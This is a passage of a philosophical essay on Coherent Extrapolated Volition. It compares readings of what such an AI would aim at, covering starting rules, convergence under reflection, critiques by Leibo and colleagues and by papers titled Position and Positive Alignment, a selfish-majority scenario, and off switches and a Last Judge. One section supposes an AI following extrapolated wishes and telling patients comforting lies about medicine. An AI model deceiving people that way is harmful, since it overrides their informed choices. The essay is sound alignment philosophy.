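Tarleton gives a similar reason for CEV in his 2010 paper, arguing that programming in any specific moral theory would run into philosophical and ethical difficulties. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post by crazy88 and a co-author, also quotes his explanation that the intent is for our volition to be "extrapolated once and acted on", and that the first extrapolation could produce an ordinary goal system for a superintelligence. Humanity would choose a goal, and the AI would pursue it without continuing to consult anyone.

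Tarleton also suggests a variant that treats individual and collective volition separately. The AI first corrects each person's factual errors and lets that person reflect. After doing this for everyone, it has the extrapolated people negotiate a combined utility function, a single scale for ranking outcomes. In Yudkowsky's version, people influence one another before anyone reaches a final view.

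Whether the AI extrapolates people's views before or after combining them could make a large difference. Two neighbours who argue for years may come to want the same thing, whereas two who reflect separately may start negotiating with firm and incompatible views. Neighbours who argue together may also talk each other into a shared prejudice. Baum could find only one discussion of social choice in work on CEV, by Tarleton, and he calls it brief. The AI can't leave the choice of order to humanity, because it would have to use one of the orders to find out what humanity chooses.

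The variant also limits what humanity could choose. People who negotiate a utility function can give the AI almost any goal, but they can't choose a constitution, or a system that doesn't maximize anything.

### What humankind would decide

Yudkowsky had already argued against that limit in a mailing-list message of 12 June 2004, *Re: Collective Volition*. He rejects an AI whose constant goal is to satisfy human utility functions. Such an AI would have the same motive to alter people as the AI in his 2008 example. Transferring the utility functions themselves to the AI avoids this problem, but he thinks it is too simple, because people don't have utility functions to transfer. Some of their decisions are about how to decide, such as whether to look for the best option or stop at one that is good enough.

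Suppose a woman looking for a flat takes the third one she sees because it will do. An AI that assumed she was trying to get the best flat in the city would keep searching. It would misrepresent her even if it knew exactly how much she liked each flat.

Yudkowsky concludes that the AI should ask what extrapolated humankind would decide, and that asking what humankind would want is only a special case. He points out that the original mathematics of expected utility also started from decisions that obey certain rules of consistency and derived wants from them.

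The AI in his message treats its own decision-making as an approximation of humankind's, so whatever decides what to do in the world also decides whether to rewrite the AI. Even the goal of doing what humankind would decide isn't fixed. He writes that the collective volition "is not an external thing that an independent FAI [Friendly AI] tries to satisfy." If everything works, switching on the AI only puts humankind's decision into effect, and that decision might be to write something other than an AI.

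This is the best support in Yudkowsky's writing for the second-order reading, since the AI has no target outside the decision. But the AI's approximation of that decision can still be good or bad. Someone who casts a sick friend's vote needn't care who wins, but she votes wrongly if her friend would have voted the other way. CEV has a standard of accuracy in the same sense, though it is harder to apply, because the friend may recover and say how she would have voted, while nobody can ask the people humankind would have become.

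Even an AI that predicted every individual's decision perfectly would need a rule for combining them. Matthew Adler, who writes about aggregating moral preferences, explains that results in social choice theory, such as Arrow's impossibility theorem, show that no rule can meet certain sets of conditions. Until somebody picks a rule, there may be no fact about what humankind would decide, and so nothing for the AI to approximate.

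The word "decide" also suggests that people do something. In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on a proposition. He thinks this might be enough for writing the successor to the first procedure. But the AI would be forecasting a vote, and even an accurate forecast doesn't mean that people have voted. They could vote later, under whatever system the AI had put in place based on the forecast.

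*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) reads CEV the opposite way, as perhaps the most perfect expression of the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that AI must help it discover and achieve. The paper rejects this idea. It holds that people acquire their ethics from their cultures and denies that they build them on a shared human core. In its retelling of the al-Qaeda thought experiment, the fundamentalists and the atheist discover that they agree on a single coherent extrapolated volition.

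The people in Yudkowsky's story agree only on a procedure, and the fundamentalists among them still expect it to favour Islam. His June message also makes it hard to describe CEV as a search for a goal that people already have. But the criticism is still partly right, because although CEV can start without a hidden goal, it needs a good deal of agreement to accomplish much. An AI can ask people with no shared core what they would decide, but it may get no coherent answer, and then it should do very little.

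### Four ways to arrive at CEV

If CEV is a way of asking humanity what a superintelligence should aim for, people with different moral views might all have reason to accept it. Arbital's page on CEV presents a claim of this kind through imagined discussions with four people who start from different ideas about what a superintelligence should do. It reports that advocates think all four discussions lead to CEV.

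| Where the person starts | Arbital's reply | What the reply supports |
|---|---|---|
| The designer decides in the end, so talk of justice is a sham | A designer can still ask what would be the least jerky thing to do | Counting everyone |
| The AI should obviously serve liberal democratic values | Those are good, but so is apple pie, and only human minds contain the full list | Examining human minds |
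| The AI must be able to grow, or it will be like one that the ancient Greeks built to promote glorious deaths in battle | Not every change is an improvement, so the AI needs a test for valid change | Adding knowledge, arguments and self-understanding |
| The AI should work out what is right | "Right" is only a word until somebody supplies a question that a computer can answer | Extrapolating the person who asks |

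Several arguments may lead to one proposal because they share a target, or they may support the same procedure for different reasons. For example, one person favours the secret ballot because it prevents bribery, and another because it spares voters from quarrels with their families. They agree until someone suggests giving each voter a receipt that shows how he voted. The second person can accept this because he can hide his receipt from his family, but the first will object that voters could now sell their votes and prove to the buyer how they voted.

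A similar test separates the arguments for CEV. Suppose the programmers propose to leave young children and uncontacted tribes out of the extrapolation. Someone who starts from fairness will object. Someone who wants a complete list of human values will object only if these people have values that nobody else has. On Arbital's theory of rightness, someone who asks what is right might need to extrapolate only herself. The arguments therefore support different parts of CEV for different reasons. Because CEV combines these parts, each argument seems to support the whole procedure.

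Arbital compares the situation to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Millikan thinks it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and Nannikan thinks it is a million times smaller. Neither wants the other's figure programmed into an AI, and both would dislike a figure in between. They can still agree to give the AI the rules of probability and a preference for simple theories, and let it reach its own conclusion.

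The scientists trust this method because they think it will find the mass, which is the same for both of them. Arbital concedes that people probably don't all carry the same implicit moral question, so Alice and Bob may expect their extrapolated volitions to differ. It then gives another reason for agreement. Alice can't easily persuade Carol, Dennis and Evelyn that the AI should follow her volition instead of Bob's, so they may as well extrapolate everybody. That is a good reason to settle, but it concerns what Alice can justify to other people and doesn't suggest that the procedure will find something they were all looking for.

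None of this undermines the second-order reading. People who want different things from an AI could still agree to let humanity choose the target, much as political opponents can agree to hold an election. But on this reading, their agreement isn't evidence that CEV has found the true target, because there is no true target until humanity chooses one.

### Two starting rules that both survive

The AI can't ask humanity anything until the programmers have defined the question. In a comment on the post by crazy88, Yudkowsky compares this to writing a chess program. The program needs a test it can apply to a position to see whether it is a win, and telling it to make good moves, or wise and well-informed ones, doesn't provide one. The rules of chess do, but programmers have no such rules for determining what humanity wants.

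The 2004 essay gives the same warning with a made-up word. You can't ask what definition of "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier. The AI has to begin with changes it already understands, such as adding knowledge, and ask the resulting person to define wisdom. It can then extrapolate towards wisdom so defined and ask again, keeping track of how far it has moved from the original person. Yudkowsky hopes the rounds will reach a steady state. He also expects the programmers to spend years testing and improving the first procedure, which may make obvious improvements to itself before it tries a complete rewrite.

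Two procedures can both reach a steady state and still give different answers. Suppose a hundred people have finished reflecting. Sixty want majority rule, and forty want a rule under which any change needs seventy votes. If the programmers start with majority rule, it survives, because the forty can't outvote the sixty. If they start with the seventy-vote rule, that survives too, because sixty votes aren't enough to replace it. The people and their wishes are the same in both cases, so only the programmers' choice explains the difference.

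If ten of the forty changed their minds, both starting points would lead to majority rule. Broad agreement can therefore make the starting point unimportant, but the AI can't assume it will find such agreement. Yudkowsky later decided to let a sufficiently strong win rewrite everything, but somebody still has to decide how strong is sufficient.

The same reasoning applies to the choice of whom to include. According to Arbital, the AI shouldn't extrapolate all mammals because, if they ought to have a say, humanity's extrapolated volitions will give them one. If the programmers include them from the start and this turns out to be a mistake, it may be impossible to undo. As Arbital also points out, this argument would justify extrapolating only the people who built the AI, since their volitions will include everybody else if that is right.

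To avoid that conclusion, Arbital instead argues that other mammals aren't sponsoring the project, letting it go ahead, or likely to get angry with people who seem to be taking over the world. It adds that living humans are a "Schelling point", a simple group that everyone involved can settle on because it stands out. Arbital includes children and uncontacted tribes even though they have no power over the project, partly because leaving them out would be jerkish.

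One commenter on the page doubts that giving every living human an equal vote stands out so clearly as the choice. Others might propose weighting people by their present influence, or including everyone who has ever lived or people who would have existed in future generations. If the point is to avoid conflict, the commenter adds, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect. Equal votes would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator.

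Arbital could reply that equal votes are fairer, whatever the investors think. But it would then be using fairness to decide who chooses the target, before humanity has had a chance to say whether it cares about fairness.

### How good a start has to be

In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky says the programmers need only a "satisfactory" definition of volition, which the AI can use to find a better one. He accepts that different satisfactory definitions may lead to different results, each best by its own criterion. The AI might survey the possible starting definitions and their results, extrapolating what humane philosophers would think of them, to see whether one is obviously best. If none is, his response is "okay. Whatever", provided we end up in a Nice Place to Live.

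This reply works only if "satisfactory" excludes enough bad procedures. The word has to mean more than "well defined", because a program that decodes the leaves of a potted plant could be well defined. It also has to mean more than that the result passes the procedure's own test, because an AI that began by extrapolating only Dennis might well conclude that Dennis should remain in charge.

Yudkowsky's condition that we end up in a nice place looks like the welfare standard or something close to it. crazy88 and the co-author use the same condition, and describe the extrapolation of an individual as a way for the first AI to learn what is of value to that person, accurately enough to work out what kind of superintelligence would lead to a nice place to live. The extrapolation can therefore be imperfect in ways that a philosophical definition of value can't. But if the AI uses it to learn what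 is valuable, humanity isn't choosing the target from scratch. Yudkowsky's comment on the post is nearer to the moral reading, since he says the aim is to pick something "close enough to a correct core metaethical structure" to cover what people want, ought to want, or might later regret asking for.

Yudkowsky also relies on an idea of fairness, since he would call it gerrymandering to search for the starting point that best suited the programmers. He allows the AI to try more than one definition of "want", but it may vary only how far to extrapolate and which of two orders to use for the steps. It may search only for coherence, and must stop at a result that is good enough. A Last Judge then checks that the answer "makes sense", which again requires some idea of what a sensible answer is.

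A defender can reply that excluding terrible procedures settles much less than choosing a target does. The organizer of a constitutional convention has to decide who may attend, and should make sure that the delegates are informed and sober. She can do this without any view about whether they should adopt a monarchy. If the programmers used standards of welfare, morality and fairness only in this way, humanity would still have a great deal to decide.

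The reply is persuasive if every acceptable starting point leaves the important questions open. It is weaker if the starting point settles one of them, as with the seventy-vote rule, or if the first group to choose can bind everyone who comes later. Yudkowsky guesses that humanity will give the successor procedure a bill of rights, and might impose it on every later system forever, even if people change their minds. A slightly different starting point could then have permanent effects.

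Even so, the second-order reading includes the value of self-determination, which the other three leave out. Yudkowsky counts it as a philosophical advantage of CEV that humanity never turns its destiny over to an external god, "even a humane external god". Such a god might look after people well, do what was right and treat everyone fairly, so his preference must rest on the value of people running their own affairs. He also worries that programmers who interfered with CEV might make a mockery of humanity's self-determination when it would have worked out anyway. Still, if extrapolated volition fails, he is willing to consider the humane god, which he calls "Applied Theology", because it would be better than being dead.

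## Whether agreement after reflection would make the targets coincide

If the hundred voters had broadly agreed, the starting rule would not have mattered, and broad agreement might seem to make the choice among the four readings unimportant too. If everyone's extrapolated wishes agreed, the AI would do the same thing whether its purpose was to help people, do what is right, treat them fairly or carry out their choice.

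Even if everyone agreed after reflection, what they agreed on could still be a failure on some readings of what coherent extrapolated volition aims at. Yudkowsky doesn't promise such agreement, though he gives several reasons to expect more of it than present politics suggests.

### Why reflection might bring people together

Yudkowsky lists four sources of disagreement that extrapolation should reduce. People guess differently about simple facts, and they find poor solutions to problems. They have impulses that would matter less if they were the people they wish they were. They also make some decisions that they wouldn't want their volitions to include.

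Suppose two brothers quarrel about damming a river. The elder has misread the map and thinks the dam would flood their parents' graves. He also dislikes the plan because his brother suggested it, and he is ashamed of this. The younger wants to block the whole river, but with another week's thought he would see that a side channel gives him enough water and lets the salmon through. He also once swore never to give way to his brother, though he wouldn't want an AI to hold him to it. If the elder read the map correctly and didn't mind whose plan it was, and the younger thought for another week and set aside his oath, both might be happy with the side channel.

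The two might also still disagree. Once the graves and the spite are no longer at issue, the elder may find he thinks rivers should run free, while the younger thinks they are there for people to use. None of the four corrections removes that difference. Correcting an error can even end an agreement. Two people may both want to ban a drug because they think it is deadly. If they learn that it is harmless, one may want to allow it while the other still wants to ban it, because he thinks intoxication is degrading.

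Yudkowsky writes without qualification that knowing more increases coherence, but his argument shows only that more knowledge removes disagreements based on ignorance. He is more careful about the wish to be a better person, which he says can make someone's volition either more or less predictable. Someone who hasn't decided what kind of person to become may be unsure about hundreds of decisions that depend on that choice.

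His remaining reason is that hatreds tend to cancel while benevolent wishes add up, like the photons in a laser. This is plausible when two groups hate each other about equally. It is less plausible when a large group despises a small one, because most of the larger group's hatred is left over. Benevolent wishes also add up only if the people who hold them agree about what helps. A missionary and a doctor may both love a dying man but disagree about whether he should spend his last week in prayer or in hospital.

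Yudkowsky also thinks that most people probably yearn to be better than they are, but he calls this intuition "worthless reasoning". He notes that ordinary people rarely appear in history books, so famous examples of kindness may be a poor guide to everyone else. The same caution applies to his use of Gandhi and Martin Luther King.

### One brain design, many moral codes

Four years later, he offered a biological reason to think that people are more alike than they seem. *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (Yudkowsky 2008) starts from the fact that complicated organs and mental abilities depend on many genes working together. Suppose an ability needs six genes, each carried by one person in ten. If people inherit the genes independently, only one in a million has all six. Everyone else gets little or no benefit, so natural selection hardly favours any of the genes.

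Evolution therefore has to build such an ability gradually. One gene spreads because it is useful by itself. Once nearly everyone has it, a second gene that depends on it becomes useful and spreads too. By the time an ability has dozens of parts, almost every member of the species has it, apart from some differences between the sexes. Yudkowsky sees the differences between people as small compared with what they share. He cites the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of traits found in every known culture, such as storytelling, promising and sexual jealousy.

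Some readers thought he had underestimated how much people differ. Natural selection can preserve a gene indefinitely if it is an advantage when rare and a disadvantage when common, and one commenter suggested that minority personality types might persist in this way. If so, there could always be a minority of people who feel, for example, unusually little sympathy.

People with identical emotions can still have incompatible wishes. Two men who are jealous over the same woman have the same feeling, but each wants the other to go away. Moral codes also consist largely of ideas, which people can change in many places at once. When a reader asked whether the argument covered ideas as well as genes, Yudkowsky replied that it didn't, so it leaves out most of what people disagree about in morality.

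Another reader, Z. M. Davis, guessed that the post was meant to support a more or less objective human morality. Davis objected that traits everybody shares can't settle a moral dispute, because nobody could hold a view contrary to human nature. Yudkowsky answered that the post wasn't meant for that purpose, but a month later he linked to it from *The Meaning of Right*, where he hopes that most people's moral opinions rest on the same standard. Similar emotions make this hope more reasonable because they usually let people understand one another's reasons, though people can still reject reasons they understand.

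### What a unanimous answer would settle

Suppose reflection leads every extrapolated person to prefer the same plan to all the alternatives. They then don't need a bargain. If Mia, Jon and Eve all like plan Q best, it wins a majority vote and has the largest sum and the largest product of gains. The AI doesn't have to decide how strong a minority must be to block a majority. On the second-order reading, the AI has all the guidance it needs, provided it has predicted people correctly.

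Unanimity shows only that a plan is fair to the people who took part. If everyone on an island agrees to catch the last of the fish, the plan may still be unfair to their grandchildren, who had no say in it.

Everyone could also want something that does none of them any good. For example, all of humanity might want to send a recording of its music to a distant galaxy, even though the recording would take millions of years to arrive, nobody now alive would learn whether anyone heard it, and each person would have to give up some comfort for the project. Getting what they want would leave each of them slightly worse off, unless the benefit of having the wish fulfilled made up for the lost comfort. The welfare reading requires people to agree about what is good for them, which is different from all wanting to send the recording.

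Everyone might want the AI to destroy all records of past massacres because they are upsetting to read. People would be happier without the records, but many of us would still think that destroying them wrongs the dead. The extrapolated people might even accept that it is wrong and want it anyway, if they cared more about their own peace of mind and had never wished to be different. The AI could then learn from their agreement what they want, but not what is right.

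Yudkowsky's 2008 theory makes this last case harder to describe, because he uses "right" for everything a person values on reflection, including peace of mind. If the AI had extrapolated everyone correctly and they all still wanted the records gone, destroying them would be right in each person's sense of the word. This follows from the theory whether or not people agree, since a correct extrapolation of one person would already show what "right" refers to when that person uses it. Agreement would show that it also refers to the same thing for everyone.

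If moral truth is independent of human values, how strongly universal agreement counts as evidence of it depends on why people agree. A thousand thermometers showing the same temperature are strong evidence if different firms made them, but much weaker evidence if they all came from one factory with a faulty gauge. Human agreement is closer to the second case if people agree because evolution gave them the same brain, or because the AI extrapolated them growing up together.

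Yudkowsky does not expect complete unanimity. He guesses that people would want the AI to look for a solution that is good enough across the range of wishes they might have. He warns that this solution might not be any individual's best decision, or even what a real, grown-up humanity would have voted for.

### Living together without agreeing

Other writers expect the most important disagreements to survive any amount of reflection. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) trace much of the thinking about AI alignment, including CEV, to what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. It holds that rational people with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would all arrive at one correct set of beliefs, values or plans. Leibo and colleagues set out to do AI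 ethics without this axiom, much as mathematicians can replace Euclid's axiom about parallel lines and get a different but consistent geometry.

CEV doesn't need an axiom this strong, since Yudkowsky expects some agreement among humans, not convergence among rational minds in general. Leibo and colleagues recognize that he treats uncertainty about the outcome as a reason for caution. Their better objection is that CEV gives people's idealized wishes authority over their actual wishes, and treats their present disagreements as mistakes or noise. This objection applies even if the idealized wishes agree about very little.

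They take their account of morality from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who distinguishes thick morality from thin. A thick morality is the detailed code of a particular community, with its own ideas of honour, duty or piety. A thin morality consists of general principles, such as fairness or the prevention of harm, that people in many communities might accept. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, an earlier paper by many of the same researchers, draws on Walzer when it denies that people build their ethics on a shared core. It adds that people feel violations of their own community's rules as strongly as violations of the rules that everyone shares, and can't easily tell the two kinds of rule apart.

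Four communities may all want to divide a harvest fairly but disagree about how to do it. One thinks fairness means equal shares, another gives more to those in need, a third rewards effort, and a fourth respects rank.

An AI running CEV would look at what people want to happen to the harvest, so it needn't assume that people who use the same word want the same thing. If Walzer is right, though, it would find agreement mostly on thin matters, and might have little to act on beyond the emergency first aid that Yudkowsky has in mind. Leibo and colleagues think people would disagree even about that. They point out that some cultures rank sacred values above survival, and that any real effort to save lives competes for resources with other things people care about.

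A superintelligent AI might at least relieve the shortage of resources. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, points out that two people who each want an apple have no conflict if there are two apples, and argues that an AI with enough resources could therefore satisfy people who still disagree with one another. But abundance helps most when people's wishes are about their own lives. One of Leibo and colleagues' examples is a religious baker who won't make a cake for a same-sex wedding. Another bakery could sell the couple a cake, but that wouldn't satisfy a neighbour who wants there to be no such weddings.

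Leibo and colleagues cite research in which disagreements persisted even when people had more education, information or time to think. Similarly, many Roman citizens had been slaves and knew what slavery was like, yet freed slaves who could afford to buy slaves often did. These examples don't test extrapolation directly, because educated people and freed slaves still have the biases and selfish motives that Yudkowsky wants the AI to correct for. But they do show that people can learn a great deal about a subject without coming to agree about it, and nobody has evidence that also correcting for those biases and motives would bring agreement.

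Leibo and colleagues also question the phrase "knew more". Communities differ over what counts as a good reason to believe something. Some rely on experiments, others on scripture, the wisdom of elders or the consensus of the group. Leibo and colleagues treat these standards as norms that vary like any others, so they do not assume that people will converge even on facts. If they are right, an AI that corrects everyone's beliefs by scientific standards has taken a side before anyone begins to reflect.

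Yudkowsky has a partial answer in a variation on the diamond example. Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but he would still be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition muddled in this case, but Fred's bewilderment also shows that his own expectations were wrong, whatever he thinks about evidence. This answer works for the diamond but is harder to apply to Leibo and colleagues' example of Christians, who believe that each person has a soul, and Buddhists, who deny it, because there may be no observation that would show either group to be wrong.

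Leibo and colleagues think AI designers should stop looking for shared values and ask how people can live together without them. People already do this through courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, much as drivers with different destinations obey the same traffic laws. Extrapolated people might well converge on institutions like these while disagreeing about nearly everything else, and on the second-order reading that would be a good result. Leibo and colleagues would presumably still object to an AI that worked out the terms by prediction, since they think people have to keep negotiating them.

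They describe CEV as an attempt to see more clearly "something true and deep", a phrase they borrow from the philosopher Richard Rorty. This description is closest to the moral reading. Their criticism is weaker against the procedural reading, because people who will never agree are the ones who most need fair terms.

### If humanity wants nothing in particular

Lasting disagreement raises a further problem for the moral reading. In 2008 Yudkowsky took "right" to name the standard that people would reach after hearing all the arguments, to the extent that the arguments lead to the same conclusion. If they don't, "right" seems to refer to nothing. That is hard to believe, because someone who tortured a child for fun would surely be doing wrong even if moral reflection never reached a settled conclusion.

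If each person's values lead to a definite standard but the standards differ, "right" still refers to something whenever anyone uses it, but what it refers to depends on the speaker. The word refers to nothing only if the speaker's own values are incoherent, for example because she would reach contradictory conclusions if she heard the same arguments in a different order.

Even then, the failure might be only partial. She might condemn torture whatever order she heard the arguments in, while her view about eating meat depended on the order. There would then be a right answer about torture but none about meat, just as some people are clearly tall and others are borderline. This seems a good defence of the theory, though it means that fewer moral questions have answers than most people suppose.

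In proposing CEV as a plan for an AI, Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may want nothing coherent, in which case the AI must not force an answer. Forcing one would mean computing something else, which he compares to fighting alligators when the job was to drain the swamp. For example, if the AI found no coherent wish about how long people should live, it could still work out which age most of them would choose on a questionnaire, but that isn't what it was meant to find.

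An empty result is much easier to accept from CEV than from a theory of what "right" means, because an AI that finds no answer can shut down, while a person often still has to choose. A woman deciding whether to report her brother to the police, for example, will either report him or not, even if her extrapolated values don't favour either choice.

### Constraints on volition, or many kinds of flourishing

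Two papers from 2026 respond to CEV in nearly opposite ways. *Position* argues that disagreement between people is less of a problem than the possibility that they agree on something bad. It cites a UNICEF estimate that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month. It also reports that only about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to bring up a child properly. This difference is rather encouraging for Yudkowsky because it suggests that many parents hit their children without believing they need to, and reflection might persuade those parents to stop.

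*Position* proposes that an AI should solve people's problems as competently as it can while remaining accurate, honest and lawful. Even extrapolated wishes may not override these constraints. For example, patients are more likely to keep taking a medicine if they have exaggerated confidence in it, so idealized humanity might approve of an AI that told them comforting lies. An AI following CEV would then tell them lies that *Position* forbids.

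Even if everyone's extrapolated self approved of the lie, the readings would still lead to different verdicts on it. The lie might do the patients good and still be wrong, and it wouldn't involve some people overruling others. *Position* describes CEV as "volitional all the way down", which is closest to the second-order reading. On that reading, the AI has done its job if it has correctly predicted that humanity would choose to permit such lies.

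*Position* defends its constraints as necessary for almost any goal, like the "primary goods" that Rawls thought people would want whatever else they wanted. This argument strongly supports accuracy, which CEV already requires because an AI can't work out what people would want if they knew more unless it gets the facts right. But it gives little support to honesty towards the patients, because lying to them serves the goal. *Position* grants that idealized humanity might not choose honesty, so an absolute ban on lying needs some other moral support. The programmers would have to supply it, which Yudkowsky declined to do in the case of a bill of rights.

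*Positive Alignment* is closer to the welfare reading. It calls for AI that actively supports human flourishing, including health, purpose, character and close relationships, and it presents CEV as a precursor. One difference it gives is that it doesn't assume flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. This is a difference only if CEV aims at human flourishing. Yet the paper's summary describes CEV as seeking what the human race would want to happen, and Ana's wish for her son showed that people may want things that don't help them flourish.

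People who care mainly about flourishing also need convergence less than people who want a single moral standard do. A monk and a ballroom dancer may both live well while wanting very different things, and neither has to persuade the other. *Positive Alignment* would accordingly let individuals and communities choose what an AI helps them with, and it warns against steering them towards someone else's idea of a good life.

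Their choices will sometimes conflict, as when the dancer wants to practise next door to the monastery, and somebody has to decide who gives way. The paper would spread such decisions among many overlapping authorities instead of giving them to one institution. These authorities could change the rules for handling such conflicts, unlike the individual volitions that Yudkowsky rejected as a starting point. But they would have to negotiate the changes, which usually favours whoever is able to wait.

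## What each reading says when a majority's wishes harm others

People can negotiate only if somebody consults them, and in the 2004 essay Yudkowsky considers a vote that does the most harm to people who don't yet exist when the AI works out what everyone wants.

Famous examples of kindness may be a poor guide to other people, so he supposes that only 20% of humanity is nice, or would become nice under extrapolation, and that the rest are selfish.

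The selfish 80% wouldn't vote for anything that hurt themselves. But they might agree that anyone with computing power may do whatever they like with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. The voters would lose nothing under this rule, unless they care about fairness. The 80% might also rewrite the procedure to stop counting the other 20%, or make sure that the 20% grew up selfish too. Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility".

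### Torture, exclusion and conversion

In all three cases the AI has predicted everybody correctly and run as designed, so nobody can blame a bug.

If the 80% permit torture, the welfare reading's verdict depends on whose good the AI was supposed to serve. The rule leaves the voters about as well off as before. The kind minority hate it, but their wish is about other people's lives, like Ana's wish for her son. The tortured minds suffer terribly, and if they count as people, the result is a catastrophe. But they had no volitions for the AI to consult when it adopted the rule, so an AI that served only the people it had extrapolated would have no reason to object.

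On the moral reading, the AI has failed, assuming that it is wrong to torture innocent minds. But on Yudkowsky's 2008 theory of rightness, if nothing in the values of the 80% condemns the torture, even after every argument, then "right" as they use the word doesn't rule it out. The 20% can still truly call it wrong, because they use the word for a different standard, and the AI has followed the more popular of the two standards.

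The procedural verdict depends on how the AI combines wishes. Under Yudkowsky's original rules, a strong minority can often block a weak majority, but here the 20% need the AI to step in, because if it does nothing, people with powerful computers can torture whomever they like. The lower bar for preventing things helps the minority, but the majority may still value their freedom enough to win. If they do, every voter has had a fair hearing, and only the minds that had no vote can complain of unfairness.

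On the second-order reading, humanity made a choice and the AI carried it out, though someone could accept this and still be appalled by the choice.

Excluding the 20% is harder to defend on the second-order reading, because part of humanity would then choose for all of it. It also looks bad on the procedural reading, because the AI would count everyone equally once and then stop doing so. On the welfare reading, the 20% might have little to complain about if the others looked after them well.

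If the AI made the 20% selfish, nobody would lose a vote, the next extrapolation would find near-complete agreement, and the converted people might be perfectly content. Judged only by equal votes or by contentment, the AI would seem to have succeeded. But as Yudkowsky explains in his 2008 posts, the conversion, like the pill that makes people want to kill, changes what people want without changing what is right. A defender of the second-order reading can also object that the 20% never chose their new values.

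Yudkowsky asks people who think humanity is rotten what they are comparing it with. Anyone who recoils from an imagined future shows that at least one human mind contains a standard by which that future is bad, and CEV is his guess at how to extract that standard. This is a good reply to a general complaint about human nature, but it doesn't help with the 80% case, because if only the 20% recoil, the AI will find their standard and then let the 80% outvote them.

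He still won't rule out such results in advance. An extra rule would complicate the procedure, add another chance of error, and perhaps forbid something that made more sense than the programmers realized. He also considers extrapolating people's compassion without their hatred. But someone would first have to judge that compassion is better, and he would rather build the ability to make that judgment into the extrapolation than rely on his own.

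### Christian Rovner asks about rights

One of Yudkowsky's questioners, Christian Rovner, was very uncomfortable with all this. Rovner's worry was that nothing in the procedure excluded the 80% case.

Yudkowsky attributed Rovner's discomfort to the belief that some things are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them, when CEV puts those things to a vote. But he argued that an AI can learn about an inalienable right only from people who believe in it, because the right "isn't recorded anywhere else". If most extrapolated people don't share the belief, the majority's view may win. The programmers could prevent this only by deciding the matter for everyone, which Yudkowsky regards as taking over the world.

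Rovner asked for the missing steps. Yudkowsky asked in return whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of an inalienable right imposed on people who didn't share it. Rovner said the minority would have power only over themselves. Yudkowsky pointed out that this already amounts to choosing an individual arrangement, which he had rejected as a starting point because humanity couldn't later leave it.

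Rovner's answer works well for the 20%, who want only to be left alone and to keep their votes. It doesn't help the tortured minds, because they can't claim power over themselves before they exist. To protect them, someone has to limit what the owner of a computer may do with it. A rule with no such limit permits the torture of people inside the machine, even though it sounds libertarian.

By this point Rovner had decided he was "a pure libertarian". He wasn't sure there was a right thing to do, but he disliked the thought of CEV coercing anybody, and he said libertarians don't impose their will on others. Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind.

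Yudkowsky then conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a starting procedure that allows coercion, even given his argument about keeping a way out. He had once been a strict libertarian who would have forbidden the slightest touch without consent. He later came to think that a world where people never affected each other without consent would lose much of human nature, some of it good. Since he wasn't sure, he preferred to leave the choice open.

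A doctor who gives the treatment that the evidence favours may kill a patient who has an undetectable allergy. She gave the wrong drug, although nobody should blame her. Yudkowsky seems to think of his own choice this way. If so, a programmer should act fairly when she doesn't know what is right, but acting fairly doesn't make the result right. This counts against the view that a fair procedure is all he wants, because he allows that a fair procedure could be the wrong one to build.

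He also predicts that humanity will recognize some inalienable rights and then complain that the first procedure should never have put them to a vote. He would still leave those rights out of the procedure because he fears choosing the wrong ones.

One could reply that he could write down only the right he is surest of, a ban on torturing innocent minds, rather than ten, and let a very large majority repeal it. If the ban turned out to be a mistake, people would only have to wait until enough of them agreed. But the programmers would have to choose the size of that majority. A 75% threshold would let the selfish 80% repeal the ban, while a 95% threshold would let a small minority keep a mistaken ban in place indefinitely.

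### Off switches and steering wheels

Yudkowsky writes, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Until the AI is irrevocably in motion, the programmers may shut it down, put that decision to a team vote, or leave it to a Last Judge. His reasons are that anyone may decline to take part in something, and that stopping leaves humanity no worse off than before.

The Last Judge should be tolerant, because even a good future will contain things that shock us. Humanity might abandon private property, or let infants develop into something other than adults, and the judge would then have to weigh the parents' grief against sophisticated moral philosophy. Yudkowsky doesn't think he would judge ten such cases correctly.

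He told Rovner that CEV could do "arbitrarily awful things" if the extrapolation failed to find what is good in people, but that the Last Judge would have to approve them first. This suggests that outcomes must meet a standard beyond following the procedure. If fairness were all that mattered, the judge would only need to check that the AI had counted everyone properly.

The judge might instead be looking for mistakes. If a calculation puts the average adult's weight at nine tonnes, we know it contains a mistake before we find it, and an awful future might likewise show that the extrapolation had gone wrong. Yudkowsky does have a general rule against trusting any part of an AI until he has seen it work better than he does. But looking for mistakes doesn't explain why programmers may also stop a CEV merely because they don't want to be part of it, even if they find no mistake.

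Still, someone can refuse a job for a reason that isn't the job's purpose. A printer may refuse to print a libel without thinking that the purpose of printing is to protect reputations. Likewise, the off switch shows that Yudkowsky cares about more than fair treatment, but it doesn't show that CEV aims at those other things.

The ban on steering, by contrast, suggests that the aim is fairness. If programmers want a good result and can recognize an awful one, it seems odd that they mustn't correct it. Yudkowsky's objection that tinkering with a running CEV is a way of taking over the world is about fairness. He also imagines the shame of having interfered with a kinder humanity using "lesser intelligence and lesser niceness". That objection is about accuracy, and someone who only wanted the AI to do what is right could share it.

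Both kinds of reason also support the limit of about three attempts. A judge who could reject a thousand futures could keep going until she found one that suited her, which would unfairly let her choose the outcome rather than just veto bad ones. Allowing many attempts might also be unsafe because, as Arbital warns, the first design to pass after a dozen tries would probably be one whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

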